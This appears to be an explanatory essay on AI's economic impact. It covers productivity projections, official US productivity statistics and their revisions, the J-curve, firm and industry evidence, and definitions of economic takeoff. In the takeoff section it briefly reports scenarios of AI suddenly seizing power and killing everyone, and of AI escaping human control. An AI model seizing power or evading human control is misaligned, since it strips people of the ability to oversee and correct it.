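The error is at most about two percentage points for the 40% saving, which is small compared with the tenfold disagreement over inputs. But the theorem could miss more than half of the gain for the 80% saving. Korinek and colleagues set σ at 0.5 and measure savings in logarithms, which makes the shortcut overestimate the gain. In their most extreme scenario, the shortcut gives a TFP gain of 14.4% by 2030 and the full model gives 13.4%, according to the MIT Stone Center.

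*AI Economics* points out that a lawyer who drafts twice as fast still has to wait for client meetings and court dates. The formula partly allows for this, because it weights drafting by its share of the lawyer's costs. Even if every case needs drafting and meetings in fixed proportions, faster drafting raises her output if she can use the freed hours to hold more meetings. But if the court has no free dates, drafting faster won't let her finish more cases.

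Whole industries can hold back growth in a similar way. If productivity rises quickly in finance and slowly in care homes, care becomes relatively expensive and takes a growing share of spending, which economists call the Baumol effect. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) allows for this in a projection for 65 US industries and still finds that AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points a year to TFP growth. SUERF's *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies*, a policy brief on the same team's earlier work, projects 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points of extra labour productivity growth in countries such as the United States. The range is 0.2 to 0.8 for countries such as Italy and Japan, which have less finance and information technology.

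### New work and faster research

Acemoglu counts the gains from AI taking over existing tasks or helping workers do them. The formula has no term for new kinds of work, which were an important part of what earlier technologies brought. Acemoglu replies that some new tasks may be harmful, such as designing systems to manipulate people online, so their revenue would overstate their value. That is a good reason to count new tasks cautiously, but it doesn't show that their net value is zero.

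Measuring a one-off saving may also miss later gains. Jones and Tonetti argue that when machines improve gradually, firms automate a task when machines and workers cost the same, so the switch saves nothing at first. The gain comes later because machines improve faster than workers, by at least 3 percentage points a year in Jones and Tonetti's historical data. At that rate, a machine that does a task 27% more cheaply than a person today would do it about 46% more cheaply in ten years. Acemoglu's 27% would then be the saving at the start of the decade, and the average over the decade would be higher.

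AI might also speed up research, which could raise growth for as long as the effect lasted. Aghion and Bunel leave this out and say their estimate may therefore be a lower bound. But they warn that a few large companies control the data and computing power that AI needs, and could keep out innovative rivals.

Korinek and colleagues do include research and find that it adds little by 2030. In their model, research receives a share of GDP that doesn't depend on AI. If AI makes the economy 5% larger, the research budget grows by 5%, and TFP growth rises from 1.00% to at most 1.05% a year. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger in 2030 than it would have been without AI. Much of this result follows from how the model is built. The model leaves out important feedback between research and automation, such as AI helping to develop better AI, and the economists say their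 estimate is probably a lower bound.

As a check, Aghion and Bunel compare AI with earlier technologies. Annual growth in European labour productivity was 1.3 percentage points higher in the 1920s, as factories adopted electricity, than before the First World War. US productivity growth rose by 0.8 points when computers and the internet spread after 1995. These figures include gains from new products and reorganised factories, which the task formula omits, but also the effects of everything else that changed in those years. It is also not yet known whether AI resembles electricity.

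### Saved time and unseen costs

The task formula assumes that workers do productive work in the hours they save, unlike the idle staff in the accounting example. Wells describes an international survey of nearly 6,000 executives in which just under 70% of firms used AI but 89% reported no effect on productivity.

Brynjolfsson's explanation is that firms first have to train staff and reorganise their work, which costs $9 or $10 for every dollar they spend on the technology. Most of that effort doesn't count as output, so measured productivity can fall before it rises. If he is right, the gain may be as large as projected but arrive later. But workers whose tasks are taken over by AI may also fail to find new jobs. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, nearly one in five workers in office and professional occupations is unemployed in 2030.

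Checking AI's work takes time too. If AI saves an analyst 24 minutes on a one-hour report, but her manager then spends ten minutes looking for mistakes, the saving falls from 40% to about 23%, or less if the manager earns more than she does. An experiment that times only the analyst would overstate the saving.

Undetected mistakes can reduce productivity more than the time spent checking for them does. In a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues included a problem they had designed to be beyond the AI's abilities. Consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to solve it than those without. On tasks that suited the AI, consultants who used it worked faster and produced better answers. The formula leaves out this improvement in quality too, so ignoring quality can make its estimate too low as well as too high.

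### The White House range

The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) reports that AI could raise GDP by 1% to more than 45%. The Council took this range from nine published estimates, which cover different regions and periods. Acemoglu's estimate is near the bottom, at 0.9% to 1.6% over ten years. Goldman Sachs's is in the middle, at 7%, and a Bank for International Settlements paper by Iñaki Aldasoro and colleagues gives 20% to 45%.

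The "more than 45%" comes from a 2001 paper by the economist Robin Hanson. It is an annual growth rate, whereas the other estimates are of how much higher GDP would be. After ten years of 45% growth, the economy would be about 41 times its original size. The Council mentions the difference between the two measures in its text and in a note, but still combines them in its headline range.

Hanson assumes that machines can do every task people do, while the other estimates assume they can replace only part of human labour. If capital earns 40% of income and the number of workers is fixed, doubling the machines raises output by only about 32% (2^0.4 is 1.32), and each further doubling requires more investment relative to output. If machines can do all the work, though, doubling them doubles output, so the economy can keep growing quickly by reinvesting what it produces. The Council leaves this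 case out of its main analysis.

Like Acemoglu's estimate and Aghion and Bunel's, the other estimates differ partly because they assume AI will affect different amounts of the economy. Aldasoro and colleagues reach 20% to 45% by assuming that AI affects every sector at least somewhat.

The Council also argues that AI investment, which raised GDP at an annual rate of 1.3% in the first half of 2025, seems to rule out the lowest estimates. But that spending is part of the cost of AI, so Acemoglu could be right about the savings even if companies invest far more than the savings justify.

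Better forecasts of what AI will be able to do might not narrow the range of projections much. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it will arrive.

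## Finding AI's effect in productivity statistics

By 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT's release, economists could start looking for its effects in official statistics instead of projecting them. In February, Erik Brynjolfsson estimated in the *Financial Times* that US labour productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double its average over the past decade, and argued that the gains from AI were arriving. In November, four economists at the Federal Reserve Board concluded that AI's effect on productivity was still small and that most of the recent improvement had older causes.

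### The official figures

Brynjolfsson's main evidence was that output had grown strongly while employment had barely grown. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which publishes the official productivity figures, had just lowered its estimate of job growth by about 403,000, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*. Wells notes that this left a gain of only 181,000 jobs for all of 2025. Brynjolfsson put fourth-quarter GDP growth at 3.7%. He thought that firms had done much of the adapting to AI and were entering a "harvest phase", but accepted that confirming a trend takes several quarters. He also co-founded Workhelix, a company that helps businesses adopt AI, so he has a commercial interest in finding that AI raises productivity.

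The official figures were less impressive. The first estimate of fourth-quarter GDP growth was only 1.4%, partly because of a government shutdown, according to Mint's *The AI productivity boom is not here (yet)*. The March edition of BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put productivity growth in 2025 at 2.2%, measured between annual averages. Productivity grew by 2.8% from the fourth quarter of 2024 to the fourth quarter of 2025, close to Brynjolfsson's number, but BLS later cut this to 2.5%, according to Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4*.

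Several other estimates also changed. The table combines figures from the August edition of BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) with figures from other releases, as reported by Quartz (2026) and in The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). The quarterly figures are annualised.

| Productivity growth | First estimate | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, annual average | 2.2% | 2.1% |
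| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.8% | 1.8%, then 1.6% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 0.8% | 0.3%, then 0.8% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 3.6% | |

In the third quarter of 2026, productivity was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. The BLS calculated this before the BEA raised its estimate of GDP growth for the quarter, which could raise the productivity figure by about 0.3 points. Even with that revision, productivity was growing at roughly the same pace as in 2025 and more slowly than in 2024, when it grew 3.0%, although far more people were using AI and the models were much better.

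Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI use is spreading quickly but that most firms use it lightly or not at all. They think the recent rise in productivity growth probably reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI, though they still expect AI to have large and lasting effects on productivity. Most of their analysis dates from June 2026, so it doesn't cover the strong third quarter.

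The timing is less clear in BLS's figures. Productivity grew by 2.1% a year between the end of 2019 and the middle of 2026, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019. In total it rose by about 14%, roughly four points more than it would have at the old rate. It was already about four points ahead of the old trend in 2021, and most of that lead came in 2020, when the pandemic closed restaurants, hotels and other businesses where output per hour is low. Productivity then fell by 1.5% in 2022, which cut the lead to about one point. The other three points came after 2022, when ChatGPT was available.

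The starting date therefore matters a great deal. Batten, in *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, dates the acceleration to the beginning of 2023 and puts growth since then at 2.7% a year. That timing seems to fit ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but some of the growth was probably recovery from the fall in productivity in 2022, so the older causes that Carollo and colleagues suggest could still explain part of the acceleration. On BLS's annual figures, growth averaged 2.4% from 2023 to 2025, but only 1.4% if 2022 is included.

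### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson's argument relies on his view that firms' unmeasured spending on training and reorganisation first lowers measured productivity and later raises it, a pattern he calls the productivity J-curve.

Suppose an insurance company has 100 staff who handle 100,000 claims a year. For one year, the company moves four of them off claims to redesign its procedures around AI. It handles 96,000 claims that year, so its measured productivity falls by 4%, although the four have created something that will be useful for years. If the statistics treated the new procedures as an investment, as they would a new office, they might show no fall. The next year the four return to claims, and with the new procedures the staff handle 110,000. Measured productivity rises by almost 15%. About 10 points of that come from the new procedures, and the rest comes from the four staff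 returning to claims.

For the whole economy, the relationship is

measured growth = true growth − s × (growth of unmeasured investment − measured growth)

where s is unmeasured investment as a share of true output, and true output includes that investment. If s is 2%, measured growth is 2%, and unmeasured investment grows by 50% in a year, the statistics understate growth by about one percentage point. If unmeasured investment later shrinks by 30% a year, they overstate growth by about 0.6 points. Measured productivity can therefore improve just because firms have stopped reorganising, before the new methods have produced anything. Once the methods do work, their benefits count as TFP growth, because the statistics don't include the new procedures among the firm's inputs.

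The size of the dip is hard to establish. The lower end of Brynjolfsson's estimate is $9 of such spending for each dollar of technology. Korinek and McKelvey estimate American AI computing at $219 billion in 2025, which at that ratio implies almost $2 trillion of such spending, or more than 6% of GDP. Companies are unlikely to have spent that much on reorganising for AI in one year, given how little most of them used it. Brynjolfsson's ratio may apply over a much longer period, or only to what ordinary firms spend on technology. In either case, the dip so far would be much smaller.

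The J-curve is compatible with weak productivity now and strong productivity later, so its supporters need to say what would count against it. It would count against the J-curve if productivity stayed flat for years after firms had finished reorganising, or if the firms that reorganised first did no better afterwards than similar firms that never did. If the later gains began in 2025, there should also be signs of large-scale investment before then. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco see few signs that firms have reorganised in the way earlier technologies required, according to Realtid's *AI ökar tempot*.

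The national figures show no obvious dip either. Productivity grew by 2.0% in 2023 and 3.0% in 2024, and the fall in 2022 came too early for language models to have caused it. Brynjolfsson could reply that growth in 2023 and 2024 would have been higher if firms had not been investing in AI. That may be true, but it makes the theory much harder to test, because researchers would have to estimate growth without AI instead of looking for a visible dip.

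### Other reasons for a rise

BLS describes productivity as the joint result of many influences, including technology, investment, management, workers' effort and how fully firms use their capacity. A year of strong productivity growth could come from any of them, or from changes in the estimates.

**Revisions.** Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025) reported 2.7% productivity growth for 2024, the same figure Brynjolfsson later gave for 2025. BLS has since raised the 2024 figure to 3.0%. Part of the increase came in March 2026, when BLS lowered its estimates of hours worked for 2024 and 2025 without changing output. The new estimates are presumably more accurate, but the revision shows how much a boom's measured size can depend on counting jobs correctly.

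**Tariffs and cautious hiring.** Firms that don't know what tariffs they'll face may put off hiring and ask their existing staff to do more, as Soumaya Keynes suggests in *Where is AI showing up in the productivity data?*. In the third quarter of 2025, output grew at an annual rate of 5.4% while hours grew by only 0.5%, according to the first estimates in The Productivity Institute's *Q3 2025 US productivity rebounds*. If caution was the reason, some of the productivity gain should disappear once firms start hiring again. Such gaps are also common. Mint calculates that output has grown at least two percentage points faster than employment in nearly a third of years since 1950.

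**The mix of workers.** Average productivity rises when people in low-productivity jobs leave the workforce, even if the remaining workers don't produce more. Suppose 90 workers produce $100,000 each and 10 produce $40,000 each, for an average of $94,000. If two of the lower-paid workers leave, the average rises by 1.2% to about $95,100, while total output falls. Mint thinks tighter immigration policy, which removed farm and construction workers, and a sharp fall in temporary employment both had this effect in 2025. Keynes says a higher minimum wage may have done the same in Britain by eliminating some low-paid jobs.

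**Remote work.** Working from home became common in 2020, so it could be one of the older causes that the Federal Reserve economists have in mind. Saving an hour's commute doesn't raise output per hour worked, but quieter surroundings or a wider choice of job applicants might. People may also work unpaid hours at home in the evening. BLS uses a household survey to try to count these hours, but if people don't report them all, measured productivity will be too high. A one-time move to remote work would not explain productivity growth in 2025 unless its benefits were still increasing.

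**The investment boom.** Building data centres raises labour productivity whether or not AI is useful to anyone. Mint cites research from the San Francisco Fed that finds underlying productivity gains close to zero after excluding the effect of investment. This explanation is a more serious problem for Brynjolfsson than the others, because a harvest should appear as productivity growth that investment can't explain.

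None of these explanations rules out an effect from AI. Most of them would raise or lower productivity by a few tenths of a point, about as much as most economists expect from AI so far.

### How long the national figures would take to settle it

Productivity growth varies so much from year to year that even a lasting improvement takes a long time to confirm. Suppose AI raises average annual growth by δ percentage points, and growth varies around its average with a standard deviation of σ. Economists usually want a test that mistakes chance for a real change only 5% of the time and that detects a real change 80% of the time (its power). The number of years needed is

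n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/δ)² ≈ 7.85 × (σ/δ)²

where 1.96 comes from the 5% requirement and 0.84 from the 80%. The formula treats the old average as known exactly and each year as independent of the last.

BLS's annual productivity growth rates from 2021 to 2025 were 2.1%, −1.5%, 2.0%, 3.0% and 2.1%, using the later estimate for 2025. Their standard deviation is about 1.75 points, but with only five years of data, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 5 points. Quarterly figures provide a rough check. In the ten quarters from the start of 2024 to the middle of 2026, annualised growth in the business sector had a standard deviation of 2.0 points. If quarters are independent, averaging four of them halves this to 1.0.

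| Increase in average growth | Years needed if σ = 1.75 | Years needed if σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 96 | 31 |
| 1 point | 24 | 8 |
| 2 points | 6 | 2 |

Without 2022, the standard deviation of the annual figures would be just under 0.5 points, and confirming a half-point rise would take about seven years. But bad years do occur, and leaving them out of the test would too often make a run of ordinary years look like a boom.

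All these waits are underestimates, because the old average isn't known exactly. The 1.5% average for 2007 to 2019 comes from only 12 years of data, so even if σ is 1.0, its standard error is 1.0/√12, or about 0.29 points. To confirm a half-point rise, the combined error in the old and new averages can be no more than 0.18 points (0.5/2.8). The old average's error alone exceeds that limit, so no number of new years would be enough. A 2-point rise is still detectable, but if σ is 1.75 it takes about 12 years instead of 6.

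A confirmed rise still wouldn't show that AI caused it. Brynjolfsson has a $400 bet with the economist Robert Gordon about how much productivity will grow this decade, according to Marketplace. BLS figures can settle the bet, but Brynjolfsson could win because of remote work or lose because of a recession unrelated to AI.

### Comparing industries

Economists can get more data by comparing industries that use AI heavily with industries that don't, but these industries also differ in many other ways.

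The information sector, which includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data centres, has had the most striking increase in productivity. Output per worker there grew by 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.2% in the whole economy, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). Growth in the sector has long been unusually fast, averaging 7.7% a year since 2010, so about six points of the latest increase need explaining.

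Only 1.8% of American workers are in this sector, but the St. Louis Fed's data imply that each produces about four times the national average. That makes the sector about 7% of the economy, so six extra points of growth there would add roughly 0.4 points to national productivity growth. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because the data measure output in 2017 prices. That contribution is large enough to matter, but it may have little to do with using AI at work. The sector includes companies that supply AI, and their output grows when customers buy more of it. Technology companies also overhired during the pandemic and later cut costs, as The Decoder notes, which would raise output per worker even without AI.

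In a study for the St. Louis Fed, which Keynes describes, other economists asked American workers how much time AI tools saved them. They then compared each industry's reported time savings with its productivity growth between the release of ChatGPT and the second quarter of 2025, after subtracting its trend from 2015 to 2019. Industries where workers reported saving the most time, such as information services and professional and technical services, also had unusually fast productivity growth. The correlation became slightly stronger when they added another quarter of data.

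Subtracting the old trend improves on simple comparisons because it removes long-standing differences, but it doesn't remove changes that came with the pandemic, such as the hiring and firing in technology. Workers' estimates of the time they save may also be wrong, as METR's trial with programmers showed, and Keynes points out that workers may not spend the saved time on anything useful. She also doubts that AI could have had such a visible effect by 2025, when under 20% of American businesses reported using it. In British data, the McKinsey adviser Tera Allas found no sign that industries using AI had unusually fast productivity growth.

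*Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) uses the BEA's detailed data on what each industry produces and uses. In its main model, AI raises productivity and reduces the inputs that industries need. But the results are less robust under different assumptions about when AI became widespread, which is an important weakness because nobody knows the right date. The main model also associates AI with a shift towards younger and less educated workers, while payroll data seem to show the opposite for at least some jobs. According to Wells, Brynjolfsson and two colleagues found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations highly exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to experienced workers. Both results could be true, since one concerns industries and the other occupations, but the contrast is a reason to be cautious about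 the model.

A study by Jonathan Haskel and others avoids the problem of dating AI by covering software in general. Haskel regards 2017 as the turning point because researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, that year. The study compares US productivity growth from 2017 to 2024 with growth from 2012 to 2017. It estimates that software accounts for as much as half of the increase in growth, through better methods of producing software and its use in other industries. Software also includes payroll systems and video games, so this figure is closer to an upper limit on AI's effect than an estimate of it. The result fits the Federal Reserve economists' view that productivity began to improve before generative AI.

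### Comparing firms

Firm-level data allow a closer comparison because economists can follow the same firm before and after it adopts AI. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) tracks large American companies from 2016 to 2025. Some of its regressions include firm fixed effects, which remove permanent differences between companies, such as Apple always earning more per employee than Walmart. The study finds no significant association between AI adoption and either revenue per employee or capital spending.

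This result is weak evidence that AI has no effect. Only 5.7% of companies had what the study calls deep adoption in 2025, up from 1% in 2022, so the sample had few heavy users, and most of them had adopted AI recently. If the J-curve is right, they would also see little or no gain at first. Fixed effects don't control for other changes within a company that may coincide with adopting AI. A company that hires a better chief executive may adopt AI and improve its sales in the same year, while a struggling company may adopt AI to cut costs.

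Revenue per employee is a poor measure of productivity in any case. If a firm dismisses its drivers and pays a delivery company instead, its revenue per employee rises, although the delivery company's employees now do the same work. Revenue also rises when a firm takes customers from a competitor, as in the earlier example of the furniture shops. Comparing the two shops would make AI look very effective, even if total furniture sales had not changed. To detect this, researchers would have to measure the whole market, including firms that lost sales to the adopters.

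Companies' own reports are even less reliable. Goldman Sachs compiled such claims and found an average productivity gain of 32%, a figure Keynes thinks deserves little trust. Goldman also found no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity across the economy, but a gain of around 30% in two specific uses (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*). These findings are compatible. If the two uses made up 2% of all work, for example, a 30% gain in them would raise overall productivity by only 0.6%.

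### Asking executives

Executives see more of their firms' work than outside researchers can, and surveys reach ordinary firms as well as famous ones. In a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, 89% reported that AI had no effect on productivity, and over 90% reported no effect on employment. Finance chiefs gave similar answers at the end of 2025 in the CFO Survey, which two regional Federal Reserve banks run with Duke University. Most firms reported little or no change in productivity over the past year, and 65% to 70% expected modest gains at most in the next.

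A later survey was more positive. For *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) asked executives at typical American firms about their use of AI and its effects. The paper describes adoption as widespread but shallow. The executives reported gains in labour productivity and expected larger ones, with the biggest in finance and high-skill services, where they exceeded 2%, according to Patria.cz's *Umělá inteligence jde zatím jen po povrchu*. Baslandze and colleagues measured smaller gains than the executives perceived.

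This gap may arise because AI improves a firm's products or customer service some time before revenue per worker rises. It may also arise because executives who have just paid for AI have a reason to believe that it works, and many can't reliably measure what their office staff produce. The survey data can't distinguish between these explanations.

Most of the reported gains came from better products and from finding or serving customers, rather than from cutting costs. Better products usually make the whole economy more productive, but finding customers may not, because a firm that reaches them first has often taken them from another firm. If much of the gain came from taking customers this way, adding up executives' answers will overstate the national effect, even if every answer is accurate.

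In the survey, capital deepening, meaning more capital per worker, explains only about 15% of the short-run productivity gain that firms attribute to AI, according to Patria.cz's *AI má jiný investiční cyklus, než předchozí technologie*. Most of these firms rent AI from other companies, as the economists explain in a column published by the Japanese research institute RIETI. For a typical firm, AI is an operating cost like electricity, and the data centres behind it are another company's capital. Any gain at such a firm comes mostly from using AI, so firm-level data are a better place to look for AI's benefits than national totals, which also include data-centre construction.

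### The likely size of the effect so far

San Francisco Fed economists put AI's contribution to productivity growth so far at about 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points, according to Realtid. A simple calculation gives a similar answer. In November 2025, 41% of American workers used generative AI at work, but they used it in just under 6% of all working hours. If people produce 25% more per hour when using AI, average output per hour rises by about 1.5%. Spread over the three years since ChatGPT's release, this is 0.5 points a year, or 0.25 points if half of the extra capacity is wasted.

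The agreement is not strong evidence, because the 25% comes from studies of particular tasks and the rest from surveys of workers. But it explains why the national figures could show almost nothing even though many people honestly report that AI saves them time. By the earlier calculation, it would take at least three decades to confirm an effect of 0.5 points a year.

Future productivity growth depends on how quickly AI use spreads. Baily, Byrne and colleagues expect generative AI to raise the level of productivity, but note that economies took a long time to absorb earlier revolutionary technologies. If the share of working hours with AI rose from 6% to 18% over three years, with the same 25% gain, it would add about one point a year to productivity growth. If the same rise took ten years, it would add only 0.3 points a year, although workers would end up just as productive.

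## Economic definitions of takeoff

On current estimates, AI has added perhaps a quarter to half a percentage point a year to American productivity growth. The economic definitions of takeoff mostly concern far larger changes, in which world output grows by 20% or even 100% in a year. These definitions differ in what an observer has to measure, especially in whether the observer has to separate AI's effect on growth from other causes.

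### Christiano's doubling test

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defined a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before the first two-year doubling. Output has to grow by about 19% a year to double in four years, so even a slow takeoff would be much faster than any growth in world output on record. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used "slow" differently in his book *Superintelligence*. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, points out that his slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries and his fast one lasts minutes to days.

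Christiano expects a slow takeoff because a weaker version of a powerful AI should be easier to build and have almost as large an impact. He thinks the best counterargument is that chimpanzees are similar to humans but have far less than a tenth of the impact. He replies that evolution never selected chimpanzees for being useful, whereas companies will design even their weaker AI systems to be useful.

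The test requires only a data series for inflation-adjusted world output. Suppose output grows by 3%, 10%, 25%, 60% and 150% in five successive years. The fifth is the first calendar year in which output doubles, and output grew 2.27-fold over the previous four, so the takeoff is slow. If the growth rates are instead 3%, 3%, 10%, 50% and 150%, output grows only 1.75-fold in the first four years, so the takeoff is fast.

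Whether a takeoff counts as slow or fast can depend on when the year begins. If growth is steady within each year, output in the slow example also doubles between the middle of the fourth year and the middle of the fifth. Output grows by only 82% in the four years before that interval (assuming 3% growth in the year before the example starts), so the same takeoff counts as fast when years are measured from midyear.

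*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* suggests that AI might improve gradually for years but remain a tiny part of the economy until it was almost transformative. Growth would then fail Christiano's test even though the technology had developed slowly. A reply to it gives a way to calculate how quickly AI would have to grow for this to happen.

If AI can fully replace people, total output is AI output plus human output. Suppose human output is roughly constant at 1 and AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 1 to 3, which takes the total from 2 to 4. Over the previous four years, AI output rose from 1/81 to 1, so the total rose from about 1.01 to 2. Ordinary growth in human output makes this more than a doubling, so the takeoff is slow. If AI output grows fivefold every year, the first one-year doubling comes when AI output goes from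 1/3 to 5/3. Total output grew by only about a third over the previous four years, so the takeoff is fast. Korinek and McKelvey's growth rates fall on both sides of the line between slow and fast takeoff, since they estimate that AI GDP grew about 2.5-fold a year in current dollars and 27-fold after adjusting for quality.

The test gives no answer if neither doubling happens. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky predicts that world output will stay on trend until advanced AI kills everyone.

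### Cotra's tenfold acceleration

Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI development, defines transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it everywhere it was profitable. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, she explains that growth accelerated roughly tenfold in the Industrial Revolution, from about 0.1% a year to 1%. It is now 2% to 3%, so transformative AI could raise it to between 20% and 30%. In the AXRP interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she gives the economy's current doubling time as 25 years. Growing ten times as fast would cut that to two and a half years.

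Cotra's definition depends on what AI could do, whether or not it is allowed to do it. If AI could run most offices, laboratories and warehouses at a profit, but governments banned it from them and world growth stayed at 3%, it would still be transformative. An observer could not tell this from growth statistics, and would have to estimate where AI would be profitable, how cheaply it could run at that scale and how the economy would respond.

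Tom Davidson leaves out this condition in an earlier report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*. He describes Cotra's transformative AI as AI that drives world output to grow at about 20% to 30% a year. This version is much easier to check, but it may put takeoff years later, because people have to adopt the AI before output can grow that fast.

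Cotra has since suggested on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that takeoff speed is easier to see in fields of physical technology, such as batteries, materials and robotics. She asks how many years of progress, at the pace of the past two decades, these fields would make in each calendar year once AI can do all their scientists' intellectual work. She still considers world output an important measure, but thinks it brings in complications her argument doesn't need.

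### Impact and capabilities

Davidson's 2023 *Takeoff speeds report* centers on the difference between what AI could do and what it does. An impact takeoff is measured by AI's effects on the world, which is the sense of takeoff used so far. In a capabilities takeoff, AI goes from significantly capable systems to billions of AGIs, systems that can do virtually all the cognitive tasks a human can.

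Either AI's capabilities or its economic impact could grow faster. If regulators and safety concerns keep advanced AI out of most workplaces for decades, capabilities will grow quickly and impact slowly. But if people adopt more advanced systems with shorter delays, impact may catch up and grow faster than capabilities. In the extreme case, regulation keeps AI out of the economy until AI suddenly seizes power.

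In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson guesses that AI will take about three years to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. He expects actual use to take about ten years to grow from 20% of economic tasks to more than 95%, because new technologies spread slowly, workers and organisations would resist, and people would be cautious about letting AI make decisions. The ten-year estimate assumes that AI remains under human control.

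Davidson measures impact by GDP because GDP tends to rise and fall with military power, technological progress and civilisation's total productive capacity.

### Doubling times and growth rates

One of his measures is the ratio between successive doubling times. In his example, world output takes 24 years to double, then 8, then 2, then 1. The growth rates in the table assume steady growth during each doubling:

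| World output | Years to double | Growth per year | Previous doubling time ÷ this one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 200 | 24 | 2.9% | |
| 200 to 400 | 8 | 9.1% | 3 |
| 400 to 800 | 2 | 41% | 4 |
| 800 to 1,600 | 1 | 100% | 2 |

Davidson calls ratios of 4 or more a fast takeoff and ratios of 2 or less a slow one. The example contains a ratio of 4 but passes Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, because output grows about 2.4-fold in the four years before the final doubling begins. In 2017 Christiano's best guess was that the ratios would be about 2. Davidson expects a couple of ratios of 3 or 4, followed by ratios slightly below 2, but he puts the chance of a ratio above 8 at more than 20%.

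He considers these ratios less arbitrary than a chosen start and end, though harder to think about. The ratios still depend on where the counting begins. Suppose the doubling time falls overnight from 24 years to one. If this happens just as a doubling finishes, the ratio is 24. If it happens 12 years into a doubling, that doubling takes 12.5 years in total, and the successive ratios are 1.9 and 12.5.

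Davidson's other GDP measure is the time growth takes to rise from 5% to 20% a year. At 5%, output doubles in about 14 years, and at 20% in just under four. He chose 5% because it is well above the recent rate of 3%, and 20% because he thinks people would then be struggling to keep up with events. Growth of 5% counts only if it comes mainly from new technology, not recovery after a war or disaster. Open Philanthropy's summary of his report puts the endpoint at 30% instead. If the growth rate doubled every three years, the higher endpoint would lengthen the takeoff from six years to almost eight.

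### The historical record

Davidson calculated past doubling times from estimates of world output compiled by David Roodman. The table gives his figures since 1100, along with the annual growth rates they imply:

| Year | Doubling time in years | Growth per year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 1,055 | 0.07% | 0.5 |
| 1500 | 539 | 0.13% | 2.0 |
| 1820 | 223 | 0.31% | 2.4 |
| 1870 | 83 | 0.84% | 2.7 |
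| 1913 | 33 | 2.1% | 2.5 |
| 1940 | 31 | 2.3% | 1.1 |
| 1962 | 26 | 2.7% | 1.2 |
| 1977 | 15 | 4.7% | 1.7 |
| 2000 | 23 | 3.1% | 0.7 |
| 2019 | 19 | 3.7% | 1.2 |

The highest ratio, 2.7, is well below Davidson's threshold for a fast takeoff, and his figures for earlier periods, which go back to 5000 BC, include no higher ratio. Even industrialisation sped up growth in moderate steps, with the doubling time falling from 223 years in 1820 to 83 in 1870 and 33 in 1913. If Davidson is right to expect ratios of 3 or 4, AI would speed up growth more sharply than industrialisation did at any step.

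However, the older figures could miss a few decades of rapid growth because they seem to be based on averages over several centuries. Davidson gives a doubling time of 83 years for 1870, only 50 years after the previous date in the table, which suggests he converted the average growth rate between dates into a doubling time. AI Impacts did find a possible ratio above 4 around the beginning of farming, between 10,000 BC and 4,000 BC, but estimates of output for that period are very rough.

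### The share of tasks AI could automate

Davidson's main measure of takeoff is the time from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate all of them. A cognitive task is any part of a job that the brain does or that someone could in principle do remotely. Working out why a pipe leaks is a cognitive task, but replacing the pipe is not. "Readily" means that automating the task would be profitable and that organisations could make the necessary changes within a year if they prioritised them. There must also be enough computing power for AI to replace everyone who does the task.

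Tasks count in proportion to what people earned by doing them in 2020:

weight of a task = pay earned while doing the task / all pay

Suppose the workforce consists of a clerk who earns $40,000 and spends half her time on invoices, and a plumber who earns $60,000 and spends a tenth of his time on them. Invoicing accounts for $26,000 of the $100,000 they earn, so its weight is 26%. AI that could do all the invoicing and nothing else would pass the 20% mark.

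Davidson thought that starting at 5% would be too early, because a single success such as automated driving might be enough to reach it, and that 50% would be too late, because AI might already be transforming the economy by then. He estimated that training AI to do every cognitive task would take about 10,000 times as much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) as training it to do 20% of them. His median estimate for the time between those two points was three years, with a 10% chance of less than about four months and a 10% chance of more than 20 years.

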